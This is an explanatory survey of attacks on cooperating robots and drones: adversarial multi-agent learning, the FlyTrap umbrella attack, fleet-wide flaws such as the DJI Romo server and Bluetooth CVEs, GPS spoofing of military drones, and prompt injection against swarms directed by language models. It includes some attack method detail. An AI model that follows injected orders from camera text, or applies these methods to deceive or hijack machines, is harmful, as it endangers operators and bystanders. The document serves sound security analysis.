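One defense is to train the team against adversaries, but any combination of robots could be compromised, which makes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 cases in a team of ten. Some methods train each robot to treat every teammate as a potential enemy, which can make the robots too cautious to cooperate well. Others train the robots on many cases but may spend too little time on each.

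The 2023 paper on mutual information regularization proposes a method called MIR3 that trains without any adversary. It subtracts a penalty from the team's usual reward:

r − λ × (mutual information between the robots' histories and their actions)

A robot's history is its past observations and actions. The penalty makes the robots' actions depend less on the details of what they have seen. A compromised member that only moves can affect its teammates only through what they observe, so the penalty leaves it less to exploit. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, raising this reward also raises a guaranteed minimum for the team's combined performance with and without attacks.

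Like AMI, MIR3 was tested on ten physical e-puck2 robots that had to gather, this time in an arena 2 meters square. The researchers trained an adversary against each team in simulation, then transferred both to the robots. MIR3 earned 14.29 percent more reward on average than the best competing method. Without robust training, several robots malfunctioned and failed to gather. The adversary misled at least one robot under each of four other robust methods, but the MIR3 robots gathered without being drawn away.

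MIR3 added little training time. It took 3 percent longer per training round than the same method without protection on the gathering task, and 11 or 17 percent longer in StarCraft, depending on the underlying method. The competing robust methods took about 2.5 to 4.5 times as long as MIR3 on the gathering task because they also trained adversaries.

Setting the strength of the penalty requires care. In one StarCraft task, a weak penalty made the team more robust and slightly improved its normal performance. A stronger one made the team ignore information it needed, and performance collapsed both with and without an attack. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* also acknowledges that training directly against an adversary may work better when a team faces only one or a few kinds of threat.

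It is unclear how well MIR3 would resist AMI, because the adversaries in its tests learned to minimize the team's reward without AMI's measure of influence or second learner. In simulation, the MIR3 robots began to chase an adversary that ran away, although they had trained only to gather. The paper presents this as an interesting new behavior, but it could be a weakness in a security team, since an intruder might use it to draw robots away from their posts.

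### Changing the messages between robots

Some learned teams exchange messages, which gives an adversary another way to mislead them. *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that changes only these messages, while every robot keeps following its own policy. The adversary intercepts the messages and flips some of the bits before passing them on.

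This attack does not require the team's networks or practice against the real team. The adversary records the robots' observations, messages and actions, and trains a surrogate policy for each robot that imitates its behavior. He also has to work out what the team is trying to achieve, because he never sees its reward. Wu and colleagues assume that well-trained robots usually choose actions that serve their goal. They therefore give the adversary a low reward for actions that the surrogates consider likely and a high reward for unlikely ones:

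adversary's reward = −average of log(probability of each robot's action)

The adversary receives a reward of about 0.1 when a robot takes an action it would normally take 90 percent of the time, and about 4.6 when it takes an action it would normally take only 1 percent of the time. The adversary then learns from the recordings alone which bits to flip to cause unlikely actions. A penalty for each flipped bit keeps the changes small.

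Wu and colleagues tested the attack on real robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. They compared the attack with flipping the same number of bits at random and averaged the results over three episodes per task.

- In the first task, robots that could not see had to catch a moving target with the help of messages from three others. Their average reward fell from −0.18 under random flipping to −0.71 under the attack.
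- The second task had a speaker that knew the right destination and a listener that did not. The listener's reward fell from −0.21 to −0.43, and it never reached the destination.
- In the third, robots searched for a target that they could see only from nearby. The paper's summary table repeats the averages under attack from the first task, but the figures for the individual robots show a drop from about 0 to about −0.8.

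Wu and colleagues summarize these results as an average reduction in reward of 201 percent across the three tasks. That number is hard to interpret because a percentage change from a reward close to zero can be almost any size. It also roughly matches the average for the first two tasks alone, 200 percent. The individual results are more informative, although three episodes is a small sample.

The attack was demonstrated on hardware, but its assumptions are demanding. The adversary needs access to every robot's observations and messages, and has to collect enough recordings to imitate the team. Wu and colleagues note that the team might detect this collection. The robots had no defenses. They suggest adding a parity bit, which records whether a message contains an odd or even number of ones. This would catch an odd number of flipped bits but miss an even number, and an adversary who can change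 the message can also change the parity bit.

### Attacking the robots that come to help

Training against one adversary may leave a team unprepared for several failures in a row. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the adversary first disrupts one member of a team and then the teammates that respond. For example, if one unit in a StarCraft battle comes under pressure, others may move to guard or heal it, and the attack stops them from doing so.

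The attack first replaces one randomly chosen unit's action with the action that the team's central value function rates worst. It then calculates which other units would change their behavior most in response and replaces their actions during the next three time steps. A separate network predicts when such a sequence would do the most damage.

The attack is far more powerful than an ordinary adversarial policy because it directly overrides the actions of several units and uses the team's own value function to choose the replacements. In practice, an adversary would have to compromise several robots at once.

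Lee and colleagues use the attack mainly to train more robust teams. Their defense, WALL, trains a team under Wolfpack attacks so that the other units learn to protect the ones being attacked. The table shows the average share of battles won across six simulated scenarios.

| How the team trained | No attack | Random attack | Attacks on one unit at a time | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
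| Without attacks | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Against random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| Against attacks on one unit at a time | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Against Wolfpack attacks (WALL) | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

WALL won the most battles under every attack without losing performance in normal conditions. Results varied widely between scenarios, which the averages do not show. In battles of eight units against eight, a single attack lasting four time steps cut the win rate of a team without robust training from 97.6 to 11.4 percent, and WALL raised it to 83.6 percent. In battles of three against three, the team without robust training still won 84.4 percent of the time.

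A year later, the same South Korean research group found that WALL's performance dropped sharply under a new attack, described in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026). The attack divides a team into two groups and hides each from the other by blanking out the relevant observations. It also replaces some of the smaller group's actions with ones that have as little connection as possible to what the other group is doing. In the battles, this typically made units retreat when they should have advanced or healed their allies.

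The researchers then trained teams under the new attack, dividing them differently in each practice battle. These teams held up better across a wide range of attacks than teams trained with WALL and the other methods. They also coped better when a unit was missing from the start, so the training also helps against ordinary breakdowns. With one unit missing, they won 88.4 percent of the eight-against-eight battles. The teams learned, for example, to send a healthy unit forward when another became vulnerable.

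Lee and colleagues report that the additional computation is moderate, but designers have to choose how large a group to attack during training. If the attacks are too severe, the team fails to learn a good policy. Both Wolfpack and the follow-up were tested in simulation, so their results do not show how real robots would behave after the same training.

### Neutral bystanders

An adversary may be unable to compromise any member of a team. Peng and colleagues study neutral agents, which share the victims' surroundings but take no part in their task. In a real deployment, such an agent would be an outside robot, such as a drone passing near a security team or another car on the road.

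The bystander has no access to the victims' reward, so its training uses visible signs of failure, mainly damage to the victims and delay to their task. It also observes only part of the scene, and may not receive any sign of whether the victims succeeded until the end. A network therefore estimates how much each step contributed to the final outcome, adjusting its estimates until they add up to that outcome. With these estimates, the bystander can learn which of its movements are useful.

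The table shows how often the victims succeeded in simulation.

| Task | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Battle, one unit against one | 100% | 4% |
| Battle, one unit against 30 | 100% | 10% |
| Battle, eight units against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Battle, ten mixed units against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Driving on a highway | 100% | 12% |
| Driving through an intersection | 72% | 28% |

The attack cut success from at least 95 percent to at most 10 percent in the battles but not in the driving tasks, although the paper claims that drop for every scenario. Both driving tasks had three adversarial vehicles, against three victims on the highway and one at the intersection. Several bystanders generally did more damage than one, but Peng and colleagues note that they are also easier to detect.

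It is unclear from these success rates how the bystanders caused the failures. A neutral vehicle might mislead another driver's policy by moving unusually, or it might get in the way. Peng and colleagues define the attack to include both, but only the first would be a weakness specific to learned policies.

Their attempts at defense had mixed results. Retraining one team against three fixed bystanders raised its success under attack from 0 to 80 percent but lowered its success without an attack from 95 to 35 percent, so the retrained team would usually fail even with no adversary present. WALL avoided such a loss, but against a different attack and with a different training method, so its result does not show that it would work here.

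An existing defense called PATROL, designed for contests between two opponents, did better in the simplest battle. With PATROL, the victim won 82 percent of the time under attack and 98 percent without one. After the adversary retrained against PATROL, the victim's win rate under attack fell to 38 percent, which shows that a defense can look effective until the adversary adapts to it. Peng and colleagues conclude more broadly that their attack is very hard to defend against with existing techniques, but they tried only a few existing defenses and one round of retraining.

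### From trained teams to fielded ones

The experiments with e-puck2 robots and in the Robotarium are the strongest evidence that an adversary can mislead physical robots that have learned to cooperate. It is unclear whether anyone has demonstrated such an attack on larger machines or outdoors. The 2026 hardware flight by Llanes and colleagues comes close because trained evaders drew two pursuers together, but those pursuers followed fixed guidance rules and did not cooperate.

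It is also unclear whether any fielded team coordinates through policies that its robots learned together. Companies that advertise artificial intelligence may use it to recognize targets or plan routes but still coordinate the team with hand-written rules. These attacks would matter most for a team that coordinates through jointly trained networks, especially if every unit sold runs the same networks. An adversary who obtained one unit could then practice against copies of the whole team.

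## Fooling security drones and taking over fleets

An adversary can buy a commercial drone or robot and practice attacking it. Researchers who studied consumer drones this way found that an umbrella with a printed pattern can draw a drone that is following someone within reach. Other researchers found flaws that expose many robots at once, because the robots share a server or run the same software.

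### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

Many camera drones can follow a person without a pilot, and some US police departments use them to track people. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, describes an attack on the way these drones keep their distance.

When the operator selects a person to follow, the drone stores an image of them. In each later image, a neural network finds the best match and draws a box around it. The drone turns or shifts to keep the box centered, and flies forward or backward to keep it the same size. A shrinking box normally means the person is walking away. The researchers designed an umbrella pattern that makes the network draw the box around only a small part of the umbrella, so the drone moves closer even if the person stands still.

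An object of length s at distance d takes up f × s / d pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. The drone approaches until the box is back to its original size, which happens at the distance

d = λ × r × d₀

Here d₀ is the original distance, λ is the size of the umbrella relative to the person, and r is the fraction of the umbrella's width inside the box. As an invented example, suppose a drone follows a person 1.6 meters tall from 10 meters away. The umbrella is 1.2 meters wide, so λ is 0.75, and the box covers 40 percent of its width. The drone stops at 0.75 × 0.4 × 10 = 3 meters, where that part of the umbrella looks as large as the whole person did from 10 meters.

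The pattern has to keep working as the drone approaches, so Xie and colleagues simulated the approach in steps and optimized the pattern to shrink the box at each distance. They also varied the viewing angle, brightness and colors so that the printed umbrella would work outdoors. Earlier attacks on tracking networks used screens, projectors or sheets of paper, which are hard to carry, hard to see from the air or hard to use in daylight.

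The researchers first tested the attack on a drone they had built, with a tracking network whose details they knew. In 100 percent of the flights, the umbrella pulled the drone close enough for capture, short-range interference with its sensors or a crash. They then tested three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, without knowing how their tracking software worked. The attack also affected these drones, and the demonstrations ended with their capture or crash, but the 100 percent figure applies only to the drone the researchers built.

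These flights used consumer drones, so the attack may not work on every model that police or security companies might use. The drone also has to be following the person with the umbrella, and the study mainly covered distances up to 20 meters. A pilot who noticed the drone approaching could presumably take control.

A captured drone is more useful to an adversary than one that has lost its target. Xie and colleagues point out that the captor can take it apart and study its software. The captor could also extract keys from a captured team member. The researchers add that the attack can protect people too, for example by letting someone catch a stalker's drone and identify its pilot.

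Xie and colleagues are skeptical of existing defenses, which look for inconsistencies in what the camera sees or how the drone moves. Some defenses check whether the box has a plausible shape, some compare it with the output of another network, such as one that recognizes body poses, and others watch for abrupt movements by the drone. They designed their method to pass all these checks. It can keep the box shaped like a person, imitate a human pose and shrink the box slowly enough to resemble someone walking away. They argue that it could also defeat future defenses of these types.

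The checks may still make the attack harder, because a pattern that has to look plausible cannot shrink the box as quickly. A sensor that measured distance directly would also hinder the attack, since the pattern affects only the camera image. But manufacturers rely on cameras partly because they are cheap and easy to install.

The researchers reported the weakness to DJI and HoverAir, according to Military.com's *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*. DJI confirmed receiving the findings, but its published reply doesn't mention a fix.

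### A server that accepted the wrong owner

FlyTrap catches one drone at a time, but a flaw in a shared server can expose every machine connected to it. In early 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to work out how his DJI Romo robot vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, so that he could steer it with a game controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

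DroneXL (2026) explains that the server checked whether a user had logged in but not which machines that user was allowed to access. Azdoufal had a valid login because he owned a Romo, so he did not have to break into the server or attack the other vacuums individually.

The flaw gave access to live video, sound and floor plans from strangers' homes, as well as physical control of the vacuums. In the original report, The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, Azdoufal says he could drive the vacuums as well as watch and listen through them, and that he tried this with a friend. That trial was a demonstration on real hardware. The reports do not describe any attempt to disrupt the vacuums' work, but someone who can drive a vacuum can presumably also interrupt its cleaning.

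Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it, so this was not a confirmed attack. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* attributes the observed activity mainly to researchers' tests and mentions no evidence that anyone misused customers' data.

Some news reports presented this as a flaw in DJI's drones, though DJI names only the Romo and some of its power stations as affected. Flash.gr's *Συναγερμός για τα drones της DJI*, for example, said the flaw affected the Mavic, Air and Mini series and could let hackers interfere with flight. The vacuums are a fleet, not a team, but the case matters for security drones because a similar mistake on a server that controls them would have much worse consequences.

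DJI says it discovered the flaw itself in late January and has since fixed it completely, without owners needing to do anything. Keller, writing for the Swiss retailer Digitec, reports that the first patch did not solve the whole problem and that a second one closed the gap by February 11. A company can repair this kind of flaw, and an adversary can exploit it, across a whole fleet at once.

An adversary can also use stolen credentials to get into a fleet's server. Lichtenberg cites a report by the French defense and security company Thales. Of the organizations in it that had suffered cloud attacks, 67 percent said credential theft was used against their cloud management systems. That figure covers businesses in general, not robot operators.

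### The same flaw in 16 drone models

Machines that run identical firmware, their built-in software, share the same weaknesses. Spain's national cybersecurity institute rates a Bluetooth flaw in DJI drones as high severity in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-78306* (2026), published in August. The affected drones accept certain commands over Bluetooth without checking who sends them. NVD's *CVE-2026-78306*, the corresponding entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists 16 affected models, from the small Neo to the Mavic 4 Pro.

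The clearest danger is disruption. According to Mondo, a Bosnian news site, researchers working under controlled conditions changed the drones' network settings, erased stored data, and restarted or switched off the drones. They also confirmed that an attacker could cut the connection between a drone and its pilot. According to NVD, this could interrupt control, video and flight data while the drone is in the air. The drone's response would then depend largely on its fail-safe.

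The researchers did not demonstrate that they could control a drone's flight. NVD describes this only as a possible consequence if an attacker first gained access to the drone's internal network. Switching off a drone in flight would bring it down, but Mondo does not say whether any drones were flying during the tests.

Two related flaws affect data and maintenance:

- NVD's *CVE-2026-77812* describes unencrypted Bluetooth messages that can reveal the password to the drone's Wi-Fi network.
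- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-78251* (2026) describes login details that are built into the firmware and identical across the affected models. Someone with access to a drone's internal network could use them to fill its storage. The drone would then stop recording its flights and might be unable to install updates. A factory reset does not remove the files.

An attack of the second kind could deprive investigators of the flight record and also block the repair.

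It is unclear whether DJI has fixed the Bluetooth flaw in all 16 models. NVD says the repair requires new firmware from DJI, and Mondo reports the latest version protects the drones. But as of late November 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-78306*, an entry from a service that tracks software flaws, gave no fixed version for the models it lists. Neither Mondo nor OffSeq found evidence of real attacks.

An attacker has to come within Bluetooth range of each drone to exploit this flaw, whereas the Romo flaw gave remote access to a worldwide fleet. Drones parked or docked together would be more exposed than the same number spread across a city.

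Digital Camera World's *The US never conducted its promised security review of DJI* describes an earlier five-month security review, authorized by DJI, of two drones, the Air 3S and the Matrice 4E. The American security company OnDefend conducted the review and found only ten problems, all low-risk. DJI published the results in May 2026. Three months later, the Air 3S was among the 16 models with the Bluetooth flaw. The reviewers may have missed the flaw or tested a different firmware version, but either way their good result did not rule out a serious flaw.

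Ruhr University Bochum (2023) reported that its researchers and their colleagues had found 16 software flaws in DJI drones, some of which let an attacker remotely bring down a flying drone in special circumstances. DJI fixed the flaws before the researchers published their findings.

### Infection from one machine to the next

An attack can also spread from one robot to another. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth setup function of several four-legged and humanoid robots made by Unitree, whose robots penetration testers had also broken into. The flaw gave an attacker within range full administrative access. Because the robots shared the same built-in keys, an infected robot could in principle find others nearby and infect them without further help from the attacker.

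Administrative access could let an attacker read sensor data, disable the robot and control its movements. The disclosure did not involve a hostile takeover of a fleet. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them. That statement does not show how many robots already in use received the update.

Security researcher Nick Aleks examines how infection could spread through a drone's normal connections. His work concerns MAVLink, a message format that drones and their control stations use to communicate. The PX4 and ArduPilot autopilots use it, as do some commercial and military drones. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarizes Aleks's approach as infecting one drone and then using it against the other drones or the station, which already trust it to some degree.

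This attack starts from a drone, whereas operators usually worry that an intruder at the station could take over the drones. The station must read the position, battery level and other data each drone sends. If its software mishandles a malicious message, the infected drone may be able to compromise the station. Because the station may control many drones, the attacker could then reach drones that never communicate with the infected one.

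In principle, an attacker who controlled the station could read its data, cut off its drones or send them commands. Laskov says that Aleks discloses vulnerabilities in MAVLink but does not report that anyone has taken over a fleet in use, or say whether developers have fixed the flaws. The evidence for this route is therefore weaker than for the Romo or the DJI Bluetooth flaw.

| Case | Access to data | Disruption | Physical control | Fix |
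|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo, 2026 | Video, sound and floor plans | Possible in principle | Remote driving | Complete by February 11, after a second patch |
| DJI Bluetooth flaw, 2026 | Wi-Fi password, through a related flaw | Demonstrated in controlled tests | Flight control not demonstrated | Needs new firmware; sources differ on whether it exists |
| Unitree robots, 2025 | Possible with administrative access | Possible with administrative access | Possible with administrative access | Mostly complete, according to Unitree |
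| Infected drones and control stations, 2026 | Possible in principle | Possible in principle | Possible in principle | None reported |

### Teams directed by language models

An adversary may be able to manipulate a team directed by a language model without exploiting a software flaw. The model receives its orders and a description of the surroundings as parts of one input, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. If a robot's camera picks up a notice saying that patrols are suspended, the model might follow the notice instead of reporting it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An image without readable words can also mislead a model that interprets pictures. A robot misled in either way could pass the error on to its teammates, as happened with the false claims that Huang and colleagues tested.

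*Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) tests defenses against a related attack, in which the adversary falsifies numbers in the reports that a language model reads. In the simulation, three drones followed preset routes and collected data from 20 ground sensors. Every 5 seconds, the model chose which sensor each drone should serve, based on each sensor's data backlog, remaining energy and signal quality.

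The adversary made some sensors look more urgent than they were and others less urgent. In the main attack, it multiplied or divided the reported values by three. Without a defense, data loss rose to 3.13 times its normal level.

The researchers tested five layers of defense:

- A report check confirms that a report comes from the right source, is recent and contains physically possible values.
- A prediction check compares the reported signal quality and energy with what the drones' positions and past activity would predict.
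- A backlog check tests whether a sensor's backlog changes by a plausible amount.
- A schedule check changes the model's plan if a sensor has waited too long or a few sensors receive too much attention.
- A fallback hands control to a simple scheduling program without a language model if too many reports or plans fail the checks. This layer also keeps a log that reveals later tampering.

The backlog check works because false reports have to stay consistent over time. Suppose a sensor holds 26 packets of data and a drone collects 24, leaving 2. If 3 new packets arrive, the sensor holds 5. An adversary who doubles every value would report 52 packets before the visit and 10 after it. But collecting 24 of 52 packets leaves 28, so a second report of 10 would require −18 new packets, which is impossible.

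The table gives averages over 30 simulated runs. The last column shows how often the drones carried out exactly the plan the adversary wanted.

| Adversary's access | Active defenses | Data loss compared with normal | Adversary's plan carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes reports in transit | None | 3.13 times | 6.6% |
| Changes reports in transit | Report check | 5.61 times | 0.1% |
| Changes reports in transit | Schedule check | 2.33 times | 6.9% |
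| Changes reports in transit | Report check and fallback | 2.24 times | 0.2% |
| Controls the software that writes the reports | Report check | 3.16 times | 7.0% |
| Controls the software that writes the reports | Report and prediction checks | 5.51 times | 0.2% |
| Controls the software that writes the reports | All five | 2.24 times | 0.2% |

Detecting the attack made data losses worse when the system had no good way to respond. The report check rejected every altered report and took away nearly all the adversary's control over the plan. But the system replaced rejected values with the last ones it had accepted, so the model kept planning from old information while other sensors overflowed. Data losses were 79 percent higher than with no defense. An adversary who can no longer steer a team could still harm it by sending false reports that leave it relying on old information.

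The schedule check did not detect the attack, but it removed 37.5 percent of the extra losses by ensuring that no sensor waited too long. The fallback did slightly better, but it left the simple program running the mission more than 90 percent of the time. Homaei and colleagues tested only one way to replace rejected values, so their results do not show that detection is harmful in general. They suggest estimating a sensor's signal quality from the drones' positions instead of reusing an old value, but did not test this.

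More cautious adversaries, whose changes were small enough to avoid most of the checks, did little damage against all five layers of defense. Losses averaged 1.02 to 1.08 times the normal level, although the most capable of these adversaries caused much larger losses in two of 30 runs. Without an attack, the defenses increased losses by 2.7 percent and took about an eighth of a millisecond per decision.

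The simulated area was only 100 meters square. Signal quality varies more over a larger area, so a wider range of false values would look physically possible. The adversary changed which sensors the drones served but not their preset routes, so the study does not show whether such an attack could cause a collision.

The checks on reports would not detect an order written on a wall, because they examine numbers. The closest test put a made-up record into the model's memory of past decisions and left the current reports unchanged. None of the layers detected it, and the drones carried out the adversary's plan 1.6 percent of the time, but data losses did not increase. The schedule check could also limit some of the damage from a written order, because it examines the plan regardless of what led to it. The fallback takes over only after repeated failures, so an order that produced an acceptable-looking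 plan would not trigger it.

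## Redirecting military drones and disrupting maneuver

Most known attacks on commercial drones and robots come from researchers' tests. In war, adversaries routinely interfere with drones, usually with radio signals rather than by exploiting software flaws. The public evidence almost entirely concerns drones that fly alone or in salvos without reacting to one another, so it shows much more about how an adversary can move a single drone than about how one could move a team.

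### Jamming, spoofing and a broken control link

A satellite navigation receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from several satellites, uses those times to calculate its distance from each one, and computes its position from the distances. In The Insider's *Lithuania says Russia can falsify GPS signals up to 280 miles deep*, cybersecurity expert Alexander Litreev explains that the signals come from more than 20,000 kilometers away and are very weak when they arrive. A much closer transmitter can therefore replace them with a signal that is only slightly stronger.

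Jamming prevents a drone from determining its position. A long-range drone can continue on inertial sensors, which track its acceleration and turns, but small errors add up because nothing outside the drone corrects them. Over 1,000 kilometers, a steady heading error of 3 degrees puts a drone about 52 kilometers off its route. A small quadcopter may instead hover, drift with the wind or land.

Spoofing leaves the drone with a position, but a false one. The autopilot steers until the reported position lies on the planned route, so

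true position = planned position − false shift

Suppose the signal shifts the reported position 1 kilometer east for every 10 kilometers of flight. The autopilot compensates by steering west, and after 300 kilometers the drone is 30 kilometers west of its route, although its data show no deviation. Experts cited in Mediafax's *Letonia sugerează că tehnologiile rusești de bruiaj ar fi putut redirecționa dronele* say such gradual changes keep the autopilot from correcting the real error. The adversary can choose the direction of the shift, but he also has to know the drone's route to choose where it ends up.

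Cutting the radio link to the operator mainly affects drones that someone flies by video, which then fall back on their fail-safe. A long-range drone on a preset route may not have such a link. A fail-safe that returns the drone to its base relies on a correct position fix, so if an adversary both cuts the link and falsifies the position, the drone may return to the wrong place.

### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

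Since March 2026, Ukrainian drones aimed at ports and refineries in northwestern Russia have repeatedly entered Finland and the Baltic states. *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (Military Times, 2026) reports incursions into Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours. The most damaging strike came in May. *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (Latvian Ministry of Defence) reports that responders found damage to four oil tanks in the city of Rēzekne. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) describes the alerts and the shootdown that followed. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that the incursions continued into November.

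| Date in 2026 | Place | Event | Recorded harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 23 | Varėna district, Lithuania | Crash after a flight over Belarus | None reported | Military Times |
| March 25 | Krāslava region, Latvia | Explosion on the ground | None reported | Military Times |
| March 25 | Auvere power station, Estonia | Drone hit the chimney | No injuries, output unaffected | Military Times |
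| May 7 | Rēzekne, Latvia | Drone hit an oil depot | Four empty tanks damaged, brief fire | Latvian Ministry of Defence |
| May 19 | Estonia | A Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a drone | None reported | Livingstone |
| May 20 | Vilnius, Lithuania | Drone alert | Airport closed, people sent to shelters | Livingstone |
| November 11 | Baltic states | At least four stray drones in one night | No injuries reported | Sytas and Golubkova |

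The British newspaper The Times counted at least ten or so drones that had probably strayed because of electronic warfare, with no casualties, according to UNIAN's August summary of the report, *Росія тероризує НАТО українськими дронами*. The political damage was larger, as the Rēzekne strike set off a dispute over air defense that brought down Latvia's government.

In Radio Svoboda's *Глава МИД Литвы*, Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, accuses Russia of deliberately redirecting the drones to the Baltic states and then spreading false claims that these countries take part in attacks on Russia. The technical evidence comes from the deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, who told Reuters in *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* that Russia had increased its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland,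 from three in early 2025 to 36 in May 2026. He put their range at 450 kilometers and said that interference with nearby mobile networks peaks during Ukrainian drone attacks.

Independent data support part of this. *Observations of Spoofing* (2026) uses ADS-B, the signals aircraft broadcast to report their positions, and finds clear evidence of spoofing combined with jamming around Kaliningrad. But neither these data nor the antenna count shows that Russia steered any particular drone.

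The range of 450 kilometers probably does not apply to drones either. Sytas reports that the regulator estimated it from disturbances in ADS-B, and airliners fly much higher than most drones. Satellite navigation signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the Earth's curvature limits a ground transmitter's reach to about

range in kilometers = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the transmitter and receiver in meters. An antenna 30 meters high could reach an airliner at 10,000 meters from about 435 kilometers away, but a drone at 500 meters from only about 115. Rēzekne is more than 300 kilometers from Kaliningrad, and Auvere more than 500. If Russian spoofing diverted the drones that struck there, the signals probably came from somewhere closer, or reached the drones earlier in their flight.

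Russia's intentions are harder to establish. In March, Military Times reported that it was unclear whether Russia was redirecting the drones or defending its ports, and Western officials described the incursions as accidents. Stronger interference during Ukrainian attacks fits both explanations, because Russia would also switch on its transmitters then to defend its ports. The geography fits both too, since Auvere is less than 50 kilometers from Ust-Luga, the port that Ukraine was attacking that night. Some of the targets were up to 1,000 kilometers from Ukraine, and over that distance the 3-degree error in the earlier example would be enough to make a drone miss by 50 kilometers.

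Mārtiņš Vargulis, a former Latvian defense official quoted by UNIAN, suggests that Russia may have discovered how much disruption a stray drone causes in NATO countries at little cost. In that case, the first incidents could have been accidental and later ones deliberate. Russia denies interfering with navigation and accuses Ukraine of attacking through Baltic airspace, an accusation the Baltic governments reject. Recovered flight data or recordings of the signals could show whether something consistently pulled the drones toward the border, but the public accounts cite neither.

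The spoofing around Kaliningrad is a confirmed attack on satellite navigation in general. Russian interference probably also diverted Ukrainian drones, since several governments have examined the incidents and concluded that it did. The claim that Russia chose where the drones would go remains unproven.

Livingstone's article also covers a separate case, in which a Russian drone hit an apartment block in Galați, Romania, and wounded two civilians on May 29, a few days after the Lithuanian regulator's statement. Russia launched that drone itself, and the article gives no evidence that anyone redirected it.

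### Russian drones diverted by Ukraine

Ukraine interferes with Russian drones in the same way. Its air force reported that Russia launched 188 drones in a raid in November 2024, and that Ukraine shot down 76, lost track of 95 and saw five fly toward Belarus. Not all of the 95 were redirected, because jamming makes some drones crash and others are decoys that run out of fuel.

On the night of September 15, 2026, NATO jets destroyed a drone over Lithuania for the first time. It was a Russian Gerbera, a cheap model often used as a decoy, but it carried explosives. Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026) reports that Lithuanian President Gitanas Nausėda, citing preliminary information, said Russia had aimed the drone at Ukraine and Ukrainian electronic warfare had thrown it off course.

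The same day, Nausėda told Lithuanian television that Russia might knowingly let drones stray into the Baltic states or Poland to keep the public tense, according to Lrytas' *G. Nausėda apie oro erdvės pažeidimus* (2026). Both statements could be true, because Ukraine could divert a drone while Russia does nothing to prevent such cases. But neither Ukraine nor Russia necessarily controls where drones come down when it diverts them to protect its own cities.

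### Iran's capture of an American drone

In December 2011, Iran displayed a nearly intact American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone. The United States acknowledged the loss, and President Barack Obama said it had asked for the aircraft back. How Iran got it is still disputed.

Iranian officials said that an electronic warfare unit had taken control of the drone. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that the unit had jammed the control link so that the drone switched to autopilot, then fed it false satellite positions. The drone supposedly landed in Iran as if it were returning to its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction.

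The drone's condition fits a controlled landing, but an aircraft that loses power or control can also come down without breaking up. The main objection to Iran's account is that American military receivers can use encrypted signals, which an adversary can jam but cannot easily imitate. The method would be much more plausible if the drone relied on civilian signals, or switched to them when it lost the encrypted ones.

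In a 2012 hardware test, researchers at the University of Texas used false civilian GPS signals to make a small helicopter drone descend. The test supports the principle behind the Iranian claim but does not show that Iran used such an attack, and only the capture itself has been established.

### Autonomy and shared information

There is no public case of an adversary redirecting a coordinated swarm by exploiting its coordination rules. The long-range drones diverted over the Baltic followed their own routes, and the reports do not suggest that one drone's false position changed another's course. Such an attack could have happened without becoming public, since armies rarely explain their losses and a misled team may leave the same wreckage as a jammed one. For now, claims about such attacks on teams have to rest on tests, simulations and how the systems work.

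The case for autonomy is that it makes drones less dependent on signals an adversary can jam. Satellite jamming will not throw a drone off course if it navigates by comparing camera images with a stored map, and cutting the video link will not save a target the drone can recognize on its own. The American interceptor system Merops already uses artificial intelligence to navigate when jamming blocks its satellite and radio signals, according to ČT24's *Rusko odklání ukrajinské drony do Pobaltí, zní z Litvy*.

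Russia is also using autonomous targeting. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) describes a drone that exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6 and killed three people. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the drone's computer was a small Nvidia model that is not sold in Russia but is available from resellers. Neither report alleges that anyone had manipulated the drone. The deaths show a risk of removing the operator's link to the drone, which is that the operator can no longer stop it from attacking the wrong target.

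The counterargument is that autonomous drones acting together have to share what they perceive, so a deception that fools one can reach the rest. In the L3Harris and Shield AI flight test, one drone's threat report was enough to reroute others. Antipov (2026), in *Восстание машин откладывается, но роботы поумнели*, explains that the network sends such a report to the whole group at once. The test used the system as intended, so it does not show whether the group would have accepted a false report.

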